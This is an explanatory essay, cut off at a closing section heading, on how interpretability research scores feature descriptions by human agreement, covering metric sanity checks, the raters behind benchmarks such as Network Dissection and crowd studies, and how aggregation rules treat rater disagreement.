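# Whose concepts count when interpretability is scored by human agreement

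## How a feature gets a description and a score

Interpretability research studies what happens inside an AI model between its input and its output. In much of this work, researchers pick out one small component of a model, give it a short description of what it responds to, such as "dogs" or "legal language", and then check the description, very often by asking people whether it fits. The check produces a score, which researchers use to compare interpretability tools and to decide which descriptions to trust.

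A feature's description and score are based on the model's activations. A neural network converts an image or a passage of text into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list from the last. The numbers at one point in this process are the activations, and a neuron is a single position in the list. "Activation" also means how strongly a neuron responds to a given input.

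Early work described neurons one at a time, in the hope that each stood for one concept. Some do, but according to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), such neurons seem to be rare in large language models, where a typical neuron responds to several things that look unrelated to a human. The paper's proposed explanation is that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons. Each concept gets a direction in the space of activations, meaning a fixed pattern spread over many neurons, and the patterns overlap. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still class this as a hypothesis, since mixed neurons can arise in other ways too. The idea nevertheless led researchers to study features, which are neurons, or directions in the activations, that an interpretability tool singles out and tries to describe.

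A common tool for finding such directions is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite another model's activations. From a list of activations h it computes a much longer list z in which nearly every entry is zero, and it then rebuilds h as a weighted sum:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each d is a learned direction, or feature, and each z is the strength of that direction in the current input. In the standard version, training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where ĥ is the rebuilt list. The first term penalises rebuilding errors, the second penalises using many directions at once, and λ sets the balance between them. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) follows the now familiar sequence of sampling a language model's activations, training the autoencoder on them, and interpreting the learned features.

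That formula doesn't refer to meaning, so a feature has only an index number after training, not a name. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on the activations of GPT-4. Without descriptions, a researcher who finds that a particular feature is active has learned almost nothing about the model.

### The usual procedure

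Researchers first run a dataset through the model and record the feature's activation on every input. The choice of dataset matters because a feature that never becomes active leaves a describer with no examples to work from. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) used 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from a large text collection and found that on average 15% of the features in a layer of one large autoencoder never became active. With text closer to the autoencoder's training data, the figure fell to 1%.

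Researchers then select some inputs, usually the few that activate the feature most, and a person or a model describes what they have in common. For *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), three paid online workers per neuron each looked at its top images, with the relevant regions highlighted, and summarised them in one sentence. People cannot do this for millions of features, so models now write most descriptions. In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) used several models in sequence. One model captions the top images, a language model condenses the captions into five candidate descriptions, and an image generator draws ten pictures for each candidate. The final choice depends largely on which candidate's pictures activate the neuron most. For text, Paulo and colleagues showed a language model 40 short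 passages per feature with the activating words marked, at a cost of about $200 per million features.

Raters then judge the description. In the crowd study reported in *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), three raters looked at the ten images that most activated each neuron and rated their agreement with the description on a five-point scale. The description's score is either the average rating or the share of top-activating inputs in which most raters find the concept. A cheaper variant uses a judge model, which is a language model that gives ratings in place of people.

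### What the scores measure

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, showed that nearly all published scores compare two lists. One holds the feature's activation on each input in the dataset. The other holds concept labels, which mark whether the concept named in the description is present in each input; where several people have judged an input, the label can be the share who said yes. The 19 existing evaluation methods they fitted into this scheme differ mainly in where the concept labels come from and in the formula that compares the lists.

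Suppose first that both lists contain only yes and no. Recall is the share of the feature's active inputs that fit the description. Precision is the share of the inputs fitting the description on which the feature is active. Intersection over union divides the number of inputs that meet both conditions by the number that meet at least one. Correlation uses every input, including those where the feature is inactive and the concept absent. It equals 1 when the two lists rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relation. These definitions of precision and recall follow Oikarinen and colleagues, who treat the description as a prediction of the feature. Other researchers treat the feature as a detector of the concept, which swaps the two terms.

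An invented example shows the differences. Of 1,000 images, 200 show animals, 50 of those show dogs, and 10 of those show poodles. A feature activates at the same strength on all 50 dog images and on no others. Three candidate descriptions score as follows.

| Description | Recall | Precision | Intersection over union | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "animal" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| "dog" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
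| "poodle" | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.44 |

The correlation for "animal" is the share of images that both activate the feature and show an animal, minus the share expected by chance, all divided by the product of the two lists' standard deviations: (0.05 − 0.05 × 0.20) ÷ √(0.05 × 0.95 × 0.20 × 0.80) ≈ 0.46.

When raters see the top ten images and are asked whether "animal" fits, they all correctly say yes, because every image shows a dog. The description gets a perfect score even though the feature is active on only a quarter of the animal images. Raters never see the 150 cats, horses and other animals on which the feature is inactive, because researchers chose the images for their high activation. More raters or more careful ones wouldn't help, because rating the top examples measures recall, which cannot distinguish "animal" from "dog".

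The same error occurs with real features. Gao and colleagues cite one that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A common automated method gives the description "stop" a high score, even though the feature is inactive in many other sentences that contain the word. Gao and colleagues expect such failures to get worse as autoencoders grow and their features become more specific.

A feature can also fail to activate on inputs that any sensible description would cover. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for this without using descriptions. They gave a language model 15 passages on which a feature was active, asked for ten similar ones, and checked whether the feature activated on them. Of 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new passages and 23 on a fifth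 or fewer. Human judges rated 79% of the new passages that failed to activate the feature "indistinguishable" from the originals, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it, so the quality of the new passages doesn't explain the failures. The 82 features are only about 6% of the 1,347, but Tian and colleagues had already dropped nearly four-fifths of their original 10,000 features because they activated too rarely to test or stopped activating once the passages were shortened. This may well have left the simpler features.

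Top examples can also make a description too narrow. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions written only from top examples tend to be concise and specific but miss much of what activates the feature more weakly. Sampling examples from the whole range of activation helps, though it sometimes produces descriptions too broad to be informative.

### Which scores pass the sanity checks

Oikarinen and colleagues turned these two errors into tests for scores. Both tests start from the correct concept for a neuron or other unit. The missing labels test deletes a random half of the positive concept labels, imitating a description that is too narrow. The extra labels test adds random false positives until the number of positives doubles, imitating a description that is too broad. A sound score should drop in both cases. They ran the tests on units from vision and language models and on simulated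 neurons that matched a concept perfectly. A score passed, roughly, if it dropped for more than 90% of units.

| Outcome | Scores |
|---|---|
| Pass both tests | Correlation; cosine similarity; intersection over union; F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall); area under the precision–recall curve |
| Fail the missing labels test | Precision; mean activation difference (average activation with the concept minus average without); inverse balanced accuracy; inverse AUC |
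| Fail the extra labels test | Recall; balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over active and silent inputs); AUC (area under the ROC curve, a ranking measure); correlation on "top-and-random" samples |
| Fail both tests | Accuracy (the share of inputs on which the lists agree); Spearman's rank correlation |
| Inconclusive | Weighted pointwise mutual information; inverse area under the precision–recall curve |

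The "inverse" scores swap the roles of the two lists. Recall failed completely because it did not drop for any unit when there were twice as many positive labels, half of them false. Correlation dropped for more than 99% of real units in each test.

Rarity causes most of the failures. In the example above, "animal" has an accuracy of 0.85 because the description and the feature agree on the 800 images without animals. Adding 99,000 more images without animals raises accuracy to 0.9985 and balanced accuracy from 0.92 to above 0.999, even though the description is as wrong as before. The correlation barely changes, from 0.46 to 0.50. Sparse autoencoders are trained so that their features are rarely active, so a score that is unreliable for rare concepts is a poor choice for them.

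Top-and-random sampling has been standard practice in scoring descriptions for language models. To save money, researchers compute the correlation on a sample made up half of top examples and half of random inputs. This can inflate the score of a description that is too broad. With 25 dog images and 25 images drawn at random from the original 1,000, "animal" would reach a correlation of about 0.86 instead of 0.46, because on such a sample the correlation measures something close to recall.

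A second experiment used units whose correct concept is known, such as the neurons in a classifier's last layer, each of which stands for one class. It measured how reliably each score ranks correct descriptions above incorrect ones, with 1 as the best possible result. Correlation reached 0.88, recall 0.67, and correlation on top-and-random samples 0.66. Last-layer neurons may differ from the hidden ones that people most want to understand, so these results deserve less weight than the two tests. Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge that passing both tests does not prove a score good, although failing either one counts against it.

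Although recall is a weak measure, it has been the usual thing to ask people for, mostly because it is cheap. It needs ratings for only a few top examples, while correlation in principle needs a concept label for every input. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimated that the full evaluation would cost about $600 for one neuron and one description, with three raters per image. They cut this to 72 cents by picking the 90 most informative images and using two raters for each. They then compared five description methods on 200 neurons from two image classifiers. The best method averaged a correlation of only 0.19. Rater error may account for part of the shortfall, and each method was limited to one simple description per neuron, but the figure is far lower than raters' approval of top examples would suggest.

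In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) class a description as weakly supported if it rests only on selected activating examples, and as moderately supported if it predicts the feature's activity on unseen inputs, including ones that don't fit the description. Stronger support requires testing the description on near misses, such as wolves for a feature described as "dog". Approval of the top examples cannot establish that a description accurately predicts activity over all inputs. Even a description that does so may not capture the feature's effect on the model's output. For example, one feature in *From Input to Output* (2026) responds to cats but makes the output more affectionate.

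However, better metrics depend more on human judgment. Recall only requires raters to judge ten pictures of obvious dogs, about which hardly anyone will disagree, while correlation requires them to judge all 1,000 images, including the ambiguous ones. If ten of the other animals are wolves and the raters count wolves as dogs, the precision of "dog" falls from 1.00 to 0.83 and its correlation from 1.00 to 0.91, although the model, the feature and the description are unchanged. The scores fall because the raters have moved the concept boundary, the line between the cases a person counts under a concept and the cases they do not.

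In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) define interpretability as the degree to which features align with concepts that humans understand. They use human-made concept labels as a practical substitute for human judgment, and argue that these labels reflect what observers consistently identify as meaningful. That may be true for a striped belly on a bird, but it is less obvious for "harmful request" or "polite", or even for "dog" when the image shows a wolf. If raters draw the boundaries of these concepts differently, the meaning assigned to a feature may depend on whose concept is used.

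## Who has supplied the human judgments

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), the earliest large benchmark, introduced the first automatic method for describing individual neurons. It matches each neuron to a fixed vocabulary of concepts. People had already marked these concepts in images, without seeing any neurons.

The method applies to image networks, in which each neuron produces a map of activations across the picture. For each neuron, Bau and colleagues set a threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceeded, enlarged the map to the size of the image and kept the regions above the threshold. They calculated the intersection over union between these regions and the regions marked with each concept. The best-scoring concept became the neuron's description if its score was above 0.04. This is a low cutoff, since the two sets of regions have to share only about a twenty-fifth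 of their combined area.

The vocabulary came from Broden, which Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing datasets. They merged synonyms so that every concept corresponded to an English word, and left out concepts with fewer than ten images. They acknowledge that a neuron scores poorly if it responds to something people would recognise but Broden lacks. One of the five datasets, ADE20K, supplied all the scene concepts and was one of two sources for objects and for object parts. Scenes, objects and parts make up more than nine-tenths of the vocabulary.

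### One annotator's concepts

A single person annotated ADE20K. *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) describes an expert annotator who outlined and named the objects in about 25,000 images, adding new names to her own dictionary as she went. According to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), she was Adela Barriuso, and the dataset's name begins with the first three letters of her first name.

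*Notes on image annotation* (Barriuso and Torralba, 2012) gives Barriuso's account of annotating the SUN database, from which ADE20K later took some of its images. She owned a clothing shop in Palma de Mallorca and annotated pictures there when it was quiet. She had no training in computer vision. English was not her first language, so she kept notebooks of English names with their Spanish equivalents. The Spanish words "biombo" and "mampara" both translated as "screen", which she was already using for computers, so she chose "folding screen" and "shower screen" instead. By 2012 she had annotated more than 250,000 objects.

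She drew some concept boundaries that another careful person might have drawn differently. She named flowers in a pot "plant" and cut flowers in a jar "flowers". She named a cake in a transparent container "container", because she did not annotate things behind glass. She generally skipped pictures that looked difficult, such as laboratories full of objects she could not name. She herself called the flower rule arbitrary, and said of the glass rule that one has to adopt some criterion "unless somebody corrects me". If the flower rule carried over into ADE20K, a neuron that is active on all flowers would score lower for the concept "flower", because potted flowers would be labeled "plant".

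A single annotator has the advantage of consistency. Zhou and colleagues had their annotator redo 61 images after six months, and she gave 82.4% of the pixels the same name as before. For 6.0% of pixels, she changed the name, as when she called the same region "snow" one time and "ground" the other. The remaining differences came from outlines and missed objects. Two experienced outside annotators also labeled 20 of the images, and they differed from her on 58.5% and 75% of pixels. These figures overstate the disagreement about concepts because they include objects that only one annotator marked. For the outside annotator who agreed with her more, such objects made up 35.8% of pixels, and objects that the two named differently made up 14.9%. That 14.9% is still about two and a half times the 6.0% for her own changes of name.

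### The same network with a different dataset

The choice of dataset can change the description a neuron receives. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) applied Network Dissection twice to one network trained to recognise scenes, once with ADE20K and once with Pascal, both part of Broden. Of 123 neurons, 60 received very different descriptions. Neuron 239, for example, was labelled "pool table" with ADE20K and "horse" with Pascal. The rival concept usually fell below the 0.04 threshold, which is evidence against the explanation that such neurons respond to both concepts and each dataset brings out one of them.

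They got a similar result with TCAV, which uses examples of a concept to learn a direction for it in the network's activations. They learned directions for 32 concepts from each dataset separately. The directions detected their concepts well, but the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are at right angles.

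The images in the two datasets also differ, so these results don't show that the annotators understood "horse" differently. Dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20K images, and Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that such differences explain the result. They recommend using a dataset that resembles the network's training data, which would help with choosing images but not names. Whoever assembles the dataset still decides which concepts a neuron can be matched to, and here that decision changed about half the descriptions of the same network.

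### Crowd workers

Bau and colleagues used raters to check their descriptions. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, saw 15 images per neuron with the most active regions highlighted, and answered yes or no to whether a phrase described most of those regions. Some phrases came from Network Dissection, and others from people who had described the same network's neurons in earlier work. Bau and colleagues kept only the neurons for which raters accepted the human description, then had a second group of raters judge the same descriptions. The last column of the table is the share of neurons kept multiplied by the second group's approval rate.

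| Layer | Neurons kept | Second group's approval of human descriptions | Approval of Network Dissection's descriptions | Human description approved twice, as a share of all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% | 49% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% | 37% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% | 53% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% | 55% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% | 69% |

The second group's approval rate of 76% to 91% covers only neurons whose descriptions had already passed once. Over all neurons, the rate is 37% to 69%. Agreement was highest in the last layer, and Bau and colleagues suggest that people are better at recognising and agreeing on objects and parts than the shapes and textures of earlier layers. A yes-or-no question can also hide differences between descriptions. For one neuron, the human description was "horizontal lines" and Network Dissection's was "crosswalk",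 and a rater looking at pictures of crosswalks could reasonably accept both.

For its crowd study, *CLIP-Dissect* hired Mechanical Turk workers in the United States who had at least 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98%, and paid them five cents per task. Three workers rated each neuron, and the average rating was 3.57 out of 5, between "neutral" and "agree". An approval rate records how often earlier clients accepted a worker's answers, so a filter this strict selects for diligent workers, and perhaps also for those who tend to answer as clients expect.

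A smaller test in the same work better shows how often two people agree. Two evaluators judged the descriptions of 500 neurons, answering yes if most of the ten top images fitted the description, maybe if around half did, and no otherwise. They gave the same answer for 68.4% of neurons. Only 2.4% got a yes from one evaluator and a no from the other, so nearly all the disagreement was over how well a description has to fit.

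*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) removed descriptions from the task. Each participant saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron and nine from the opposite extreme, then picked which of two new images would activate it more. The study collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people, covering 767 neurons in nine networks. Participants who saw natural images were correct about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their accuracy dropped sharply when the new images came from less extreme parts of the activation range.

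The correct answer in this task comes from the network, not from other raters. Participants don't have to agree on a word and can succeed by noticing a texture that has no name. The score still depends on human perception, because a neuron that responds to a pattern people don't notice would score no better than chance.

Zimmermann and colleagues admitted only workers from the United States, Canada, Great Britain, Australia, New Zealand and Ireland. Workers needed at least 2,000 approved tasks and a 99% approval rate, and the target pay was $15 an hour. The researchers wanted people with adequate English, and they thought it unethical to recruit where this pay would be unreasonably higher than pay for other work. Both crowd studies made country a condition for hiring and did not set out to measure its effect.

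Of 133,310 trials, 76,000 passed the quality checks. Reasons for exclusion included answering implausibly fast and failing more than one of five trials the researchers picked as obvious. Presumably this removed mostly inattentive workers, but someone who saw the images differently from the researchers could have failed the obvious trials too. The excluded responses are still in the public dataset, so other researchers could look into this.

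### Researchers as raters

With sparse autoencoders, research teams began doing much of the rating themselves. In 2023 Adam Jermyn, a researcher at Anthropic, scored 162 features and neurons from a very small language model for a study he co-authored. He rated them blind, using examples from the whole range of activation. The median neuron scored zero, meaning that he could not form a hypothesis about it, while features scored far higher.

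Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, used five raters for 150 features from one language model and seven raters for 192 features from another. The raters saw the features in random order, without knowing which type of autoencoder had produced them, and answered yes, maybe or no to whether each was interpretable. The researchers write "we rated" and thank a colleague for help with describing features, so the raters were probably the researchers and people close to them. The numbers also imply that only one person rated each feature, so the study could compare autoencoders but not show whether two raters would agree about a particular feature.

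Much the same team rated a later design. In *Jumping Ahead* (2024), Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues collected 405 ratings from five people, who judged whether each feature was "mostly monosemantic", meaning that it responds to one thing. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a large public release of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, repeats these findings without adding ratings, so the human evidence in both papers comes from the same five people.

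The "crowdworkers" in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) came from the Slack channel of ARENA, a training programme in AI safety, and the paper describes the channel's members as machine learning researchers interested in alignment and safety. They wrote a description of each feature and rated its interpretability from 0 to 100. Random neurons averaged 32.6 and random autoencoder features 52.8. The paper acknowledges that the choice of raters "certainly influenced our results" and that a random sample of people would probably have varied more.

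It also reports that raters often made the error of describing features by topic, such as "text about politics", and overlooking grammar, such as "plural nouns". This may have affected the scores. Features that mattered most for matching verbs to their subjects averaged 62.3, compared with 81.5 for features that mattered most for classifying biographies by profession. The gap is consistent with raters noticing topics more readily than grammar, though the two sets of features could differ in other ways.

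Practice varies in work from 2025 and 2026. Oikarinen and colleagues returned to paid crowd workers, using the better measures described above, while Klotz and colleagues rely on concept labels that people made beforehand. For *C²R* (2026), three people from a university, with high-school-level English, reviewed 30 features to check whether a judge model could stand in for human raters. Roy, Misra and Singh (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification*, report a collapse in interpretability and state that they conducted no human evaluation. These papers are too few to show how common each practice is.

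### The case for human agreement

These groups of raters are narrow, but there are good reasons to consult people. Descriptions are meant to help people understand a model, and a description that nobody can apply fails to do that. Bau and colleagues argue that the idea of a neuron "mixing up" concepts depends on human perception, so any measure of interpretability has to refer to human concepts. People can also reveal problems that comparing activations would not. Ramaswamy and colleagues gave 125 Mechanical Turk workers explanations of different lengths and asked them to find the listed concepts in an image. The workers recognised 71.7% of the concepts when there were eight but only 56.8% when there were 32, so an explanation that long might be accurate and still be of little use.

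If explanations are for people, the best raters are the people who will use them. By that standard the ARENA members were a reasonable choice, since safety researchers are among the main users of autoencoders. Their ratings may be better evidence about that use than a survey of the public would be, but they are much weaker evidence of whether a doctor or a regulator would understand the descriptions.

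Agreement also guards against researchers who see patterns that are not there, or who favour their own methods. Zimmermann and colleagues hypothesised that larger networks and datasets might make neurons easier to interpret, but they found no such effect in their participants' answers. The blinded raters in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* scored the new design 0.13 points higher than the old one on a scale from 0 to 2, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26, and the paper concludes only that the new features are "at least comparable". A lone rater offers less protection because, although blinding stops the rater from favouring a method, they still use their own concepts to judge which patterns are sensible.

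Bau and colleagues tested something close to the objection that people can read a concept into almost anything. They applied a random rotation to one layer's activations, so that each new "neuron" was a mixture of the old ones. The number of distinct concepts with a matching neuron fell by 80%, even though the network computes exactly the same outputs if the next layer undoes the rotation. The original matches must therefore reflect something about the network, and not only the habits of the people who made the vocabulary. But the experiment also shows that a network can lose most of its match with human concepts without any change in what it does.

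The last argument is that researchers seldom have another answer key. A classifier's final layer is an exception, because its class names made it possible to test *CLIP-Dissect* without raters. The network's own activations provide an answer key for the prediction task of Zimmermann and colleagues, but that task tests whether people can see a pattern, not what to call it. Someone still has to decide whether a potted flower counts as a flower, and if two raters disagree, the activations can't show whether either is wrong.

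## Mistake, vagueness and difference of concept among raters

Suppose ten people look at a photograph of a wolf and say whether it shows a dog. Three say yes and seven say no. The three may have said yes by mistake, because they clicked too fast or misread the question. The wolf may be a borderline case for everyone, so any of the ten could have answered either way. Or, without any mistake or hesitation, the three may use "dog" for the whole dog family and the seven only for the domestic animal.

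A second round of ratings from the same people can separate these explanations, which all give the same count in a single round. If every rater is unsure and says yes with probability 0.3, one person's two answers match 58% of the time (0.3² + 0.7²), and so do two different people's answers. If instead three people in ten hold the wider concept, two people picked at random still match 58% of the time, but each person always repeats their own answer.

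| Source of disagreement | Where it appears | Same rater, same image, later | Rater's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | On any image, including easy ones | Answer usually changes | Uninformative |
| Borderline case | On the same images for most raters | Answer may change | Low |
| Difference of concept | On one kind of image, with the same raters on the same side | Answer stays | High |

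Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, write a similar division as an equation. The rating that person i gives item j on occasion t is

rating = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

where μ is the true answer, β the difficulty of the item, ρ the rater's stable tendency and σ a momentary lapse. In one of their illustrations, two raters judge the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of fractures. One answers "true" on both occasions and the other "false" on both, and the difference comes from medical knowledge. A stable answer can therefore still be a mistake. Chew and colleagues also give a version for subjective tasks, in which the true answer itself may differ from rater to rater. A wider concept of "dog" would not appear as a general tendency to say yes, since it changes the answer only for wolves and similar animals.

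The task can cause disagreement too. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of work on rater disagreement, lists unclear questions and poor interfaces as causes, alongside properties of the data and the raters. The task may have caused the disagreement between the two evaluators in *CLIP-Dissect*.

### Agreement beyond chance

Researchers usually summarise disagreement with a coefficient that corrects for lucky matches. Say that two raters each mark 10 of 100 images as showing a concept, and that they agree on 90 images. That sounds high, but both say no so often that they would agree on most images even if they answered at random. The agreement expected by chance is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa is the agreement achieved above chance, divided by the most that was achievable above chance:

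κ = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

This figure is based on five images that both raters marked and ten that only one marked. They agreed on a third of the 15 images where either saw the concept.

The score also depends on how chance agreement is defined. Gwet's AC1 defines it as 2p(1 − p), where p is the average share of yes answers. Here that is 0.18, which gives the same ratings a score of 0.88. Coefficients with different names are therefore hard to compare, and a "moderate" value means little without the base rate. Two other coefficients appear below: Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement among more than two raters, and Krippendorff's alpha, which also handles ordered scales and missing ratings.

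None of these coefficients identifies the cause of a disagreement. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), annotators deciding whether a text was stigmatising agreed on 66% of items, with an AC1 of 0.40. In the third round agreement fell to 39%, apparently because of a new annotator, whose AC1 with the two returning annotators was 0.08 and 0.11. These low scores don't show whether the new annotator was careless, had misread the instructions, or had a different idea of stigma.

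### A crowd study with an answer key

For neuron descriptions, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues tried to measure rater error directly. The published version of their crowd study, *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), revises several figures from the 2025 version. In each task, a Mechanical Turk worker saw one description and 15 images and selected those that contained the concept. Each task paid five cents and took about 15 seconds, or roughly a second per image.

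Oikarinen and colleagues first ran a trial on ten neurons, using concepts already labeled in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into classes. Nine workers rated each of 600 images per neuron, for a total of 54,000 ratings. Workers disagreed with the ImageNet labels about 23% of the time, even though the researchers had picked classes they considered fairly unambiguous. The earlier 2025 version gave the rate as 13%. The researchers count every such disagreement as an error, but ImageNet names only one thing per photograph, so a worker who correctly spots a second object is marked wrong. They acknowledge that the ImageNet labels contain some errors and ambiguity.

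Even at the lower rate, most of a rater's marks are wrong when a concept is rare. If 100 of 10,000 images show the concept, a rater with a 13% error rate correctly marks 87 of them and wrongly marks 1,287 of the rest. At 23%, the figures are 77 and 2,277. A description that matched its feature perfectly would then have a correlation of only 0.13 with the rater's answers. Real workers presumably do better on obvious cases, since few people would mark a truck as a goldfish. But most images don't show any given concept, so even a low error rate on those images can produce more false marks than there are true cases.

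The study reduces cost and noise with two techniques. First, SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, estimates which images are likely to contain the concept. The researchers favour images with both a high estimate and a high activation, then weight the results to correct for this selection. The second technique is a rule for combining ratings. Together they reduced the estimated cost of the main study from about $90,000 to $2,160, which covered 1,000 neuron-description pairs, with 180 images per pair and three raters per image.

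### Turning three ratings into one answer

The combining rule is an application of Bayes' theorem. Let π be the probability, before anyone has looked, that the concept is present in an image, and let η be the raters' error rate. If k of m raters say yes, then

P(present) = π(1 − η)ᵏηᵐ⁻ᵏ ÷ [π(1 − η)ᵏηᵐ⁻ᵏ + (1 − π)ηᵏ(1 − η)ᵐ⁻ᵏ]

The first product is the probability that the concept is present and the raters answer as they did. The denominator adds the probability that the concept is absent and the raters give the same answers. With three raters, the results depend heavily on the two assumed rates.

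| Error rate η | Prior π | Three of three say yes | Two of three say yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 1% | 75% | 6% |
| 13% | 5% | 94% | 26% |
| 23% | 1% | 27% | 3% |
| 23% | 5% | 66% | 15% |

Majority vote would record the concept as present in all eight cases. The formula gives much less weight to a two-to-one vote because, for a rare concept, two false alarms are a more likely explanation than one oversight.

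The published study used a prior of 5% in one version and SigLIP's estimate for each image in another. The choice had a large effect on the scores. For neurons from one of the two networks, the best description method, Linear Explanations, averaged a correlation of 0.12 with majority vote, 0.10 with the 5% prior and 0.25 with the SigLIP prior, all from the same human ratings. Linear Explanations also used SigLIP to choose its descriptions, so a SigLIP prior may well favour it. It still came first with the 5% prior, but its lead over *CLIP-Dissect* was then not statistically significant for either network. Replacing SigLIP with its successor, SigLIP 2, did not change which method came first, but the two models are so closely related that this is a weak check.

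The formula assumes that each image has one true answer, that every rater errs at the same rate, and that raters err independently. The trial ratings cast doubt on the assumptions about error. If each rater erred independently on 23% of images, whatever the correct answer, Fleiss's kappa could not exceed (1 − 2 × 0.23)² ≈ 0.29, however common the concept was. The workers' kappa was 0.395. Either their error rate depended on the correct answer, or they tended to contradict ImageNet on the same images. Borderline cases would produce the second pattern, and so would a concept that many workers share but that differs from the one behind ImageNet's labels. Oikarinen and colleagues also tried a formula in which the error rate varies by image and concept. It did slightly worse, possibly because nine ratings are too few to estimate a separate rate for each image.

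The assumption of one true answer matters more for whose concept a score encodes. In the wolf example, suppose that three people in ten consistently count wolves as dogs, the other seven never do, and nobody makes a mistake. Majority vote over ten such raters records every wolf as "not a dog". With a 23% error rate and a 5% prior, the formula puts the probability that a wolf is a dog at 0.04%. Adding more raters in the same proportions pushes that probability closer to zero, because the formula can only represent a steady minority as people who keep making mistakes.

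Small panels can also make a consistent difference between raters look like noise. If researchers draw three new raters at random for each image, the wider concept wins the majority vote on about 22% of the wolves, so the labels vary from one wolf to the next depending on which raters were drawn.

The aggregation rule uses the majority's concept, though no one has argued that it should. For animal words such as "dog", it is reasonable to say that the minority is wrong about the word, or that a description should follow majority usage because most of its readers will use the word that way. Both positions are harder to defend for "harmful request", and there is evidence that people's concepts differ even for common nouns.

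### Raters who can say they are unsure

A yes-or-no question also forces a hesitant rater to sound certain. Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, let people state their doubt. They used CUB, a set of bird photographs annotated for 28 groups of concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape. CUB's original annotators could mark their certainty only as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". These labels don't show how sure "probably" is, or whether an annotator was unsure between two colours or among all of them.

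For the new ratings, 89 online participants each saw two photographs. For every group of concepts, they ticked the options they found plausible and dragged a bar to give each one a probability, which produced 4,984 graded ratings. Someone who could not see the bird's tail could divide the probability among several tail shapes, whereas the usual format would have recorded a guess. The models under study had misclassified about half the photographs, so participants may have expressed more doubt than they would about typical pictures.

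Collins and colleagues compared these probabilities with reference answers averaged over the original annotations of the same species. Most participants were reasonably well calibrated, meaning that options they rated at 70%, for example, were correct about 70% of the time. This was partly because many options were rare colours, such as purple, that were easy to rate at zero. On average, participants set small probabilities too low and large ones too high, and they chose 0 and 100 most often. Collins and colleagues stress that their reference answers are not definitive truth. A participant who confidently sees brown where the reference answer is "buff" counts as badly calibrated, so a difference of concept is again recorded as error.

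They then used the graded ratings with models that predict concepts first and then the species, so a person can correct a wrong concept. These models worked poorly with graded corrections. Some corrections helped, but others changed a correct species prediction to an incorrect one. Training on uncertain concept labels reduced the problem but didn't remove it. A model built for yes-or-no answers may need retraining before it can benefit from answers that express uncertainty.

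Raters' stated doubt can also help separate borderline cases from differences of concept. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), raters judged whether one sentence follows from another. They could choose more than one answer, but in 83% of responses they chose only one. The paper concludes that much of the variation comes from differences between individuals, and less from each individual's uncertainty. This fits the idea that raters hold different standards for "follows", but raters who are in doubt may also choose a single answer to save effort, or because they round towards certainty, as the participants of Collins and colleagues did. The paper also found variation on items that an earlier, smaller group of raters had judged unanimously, so unanimity among a few raters is weak evidence that a concept is shared.

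### Keeping the whole distribution

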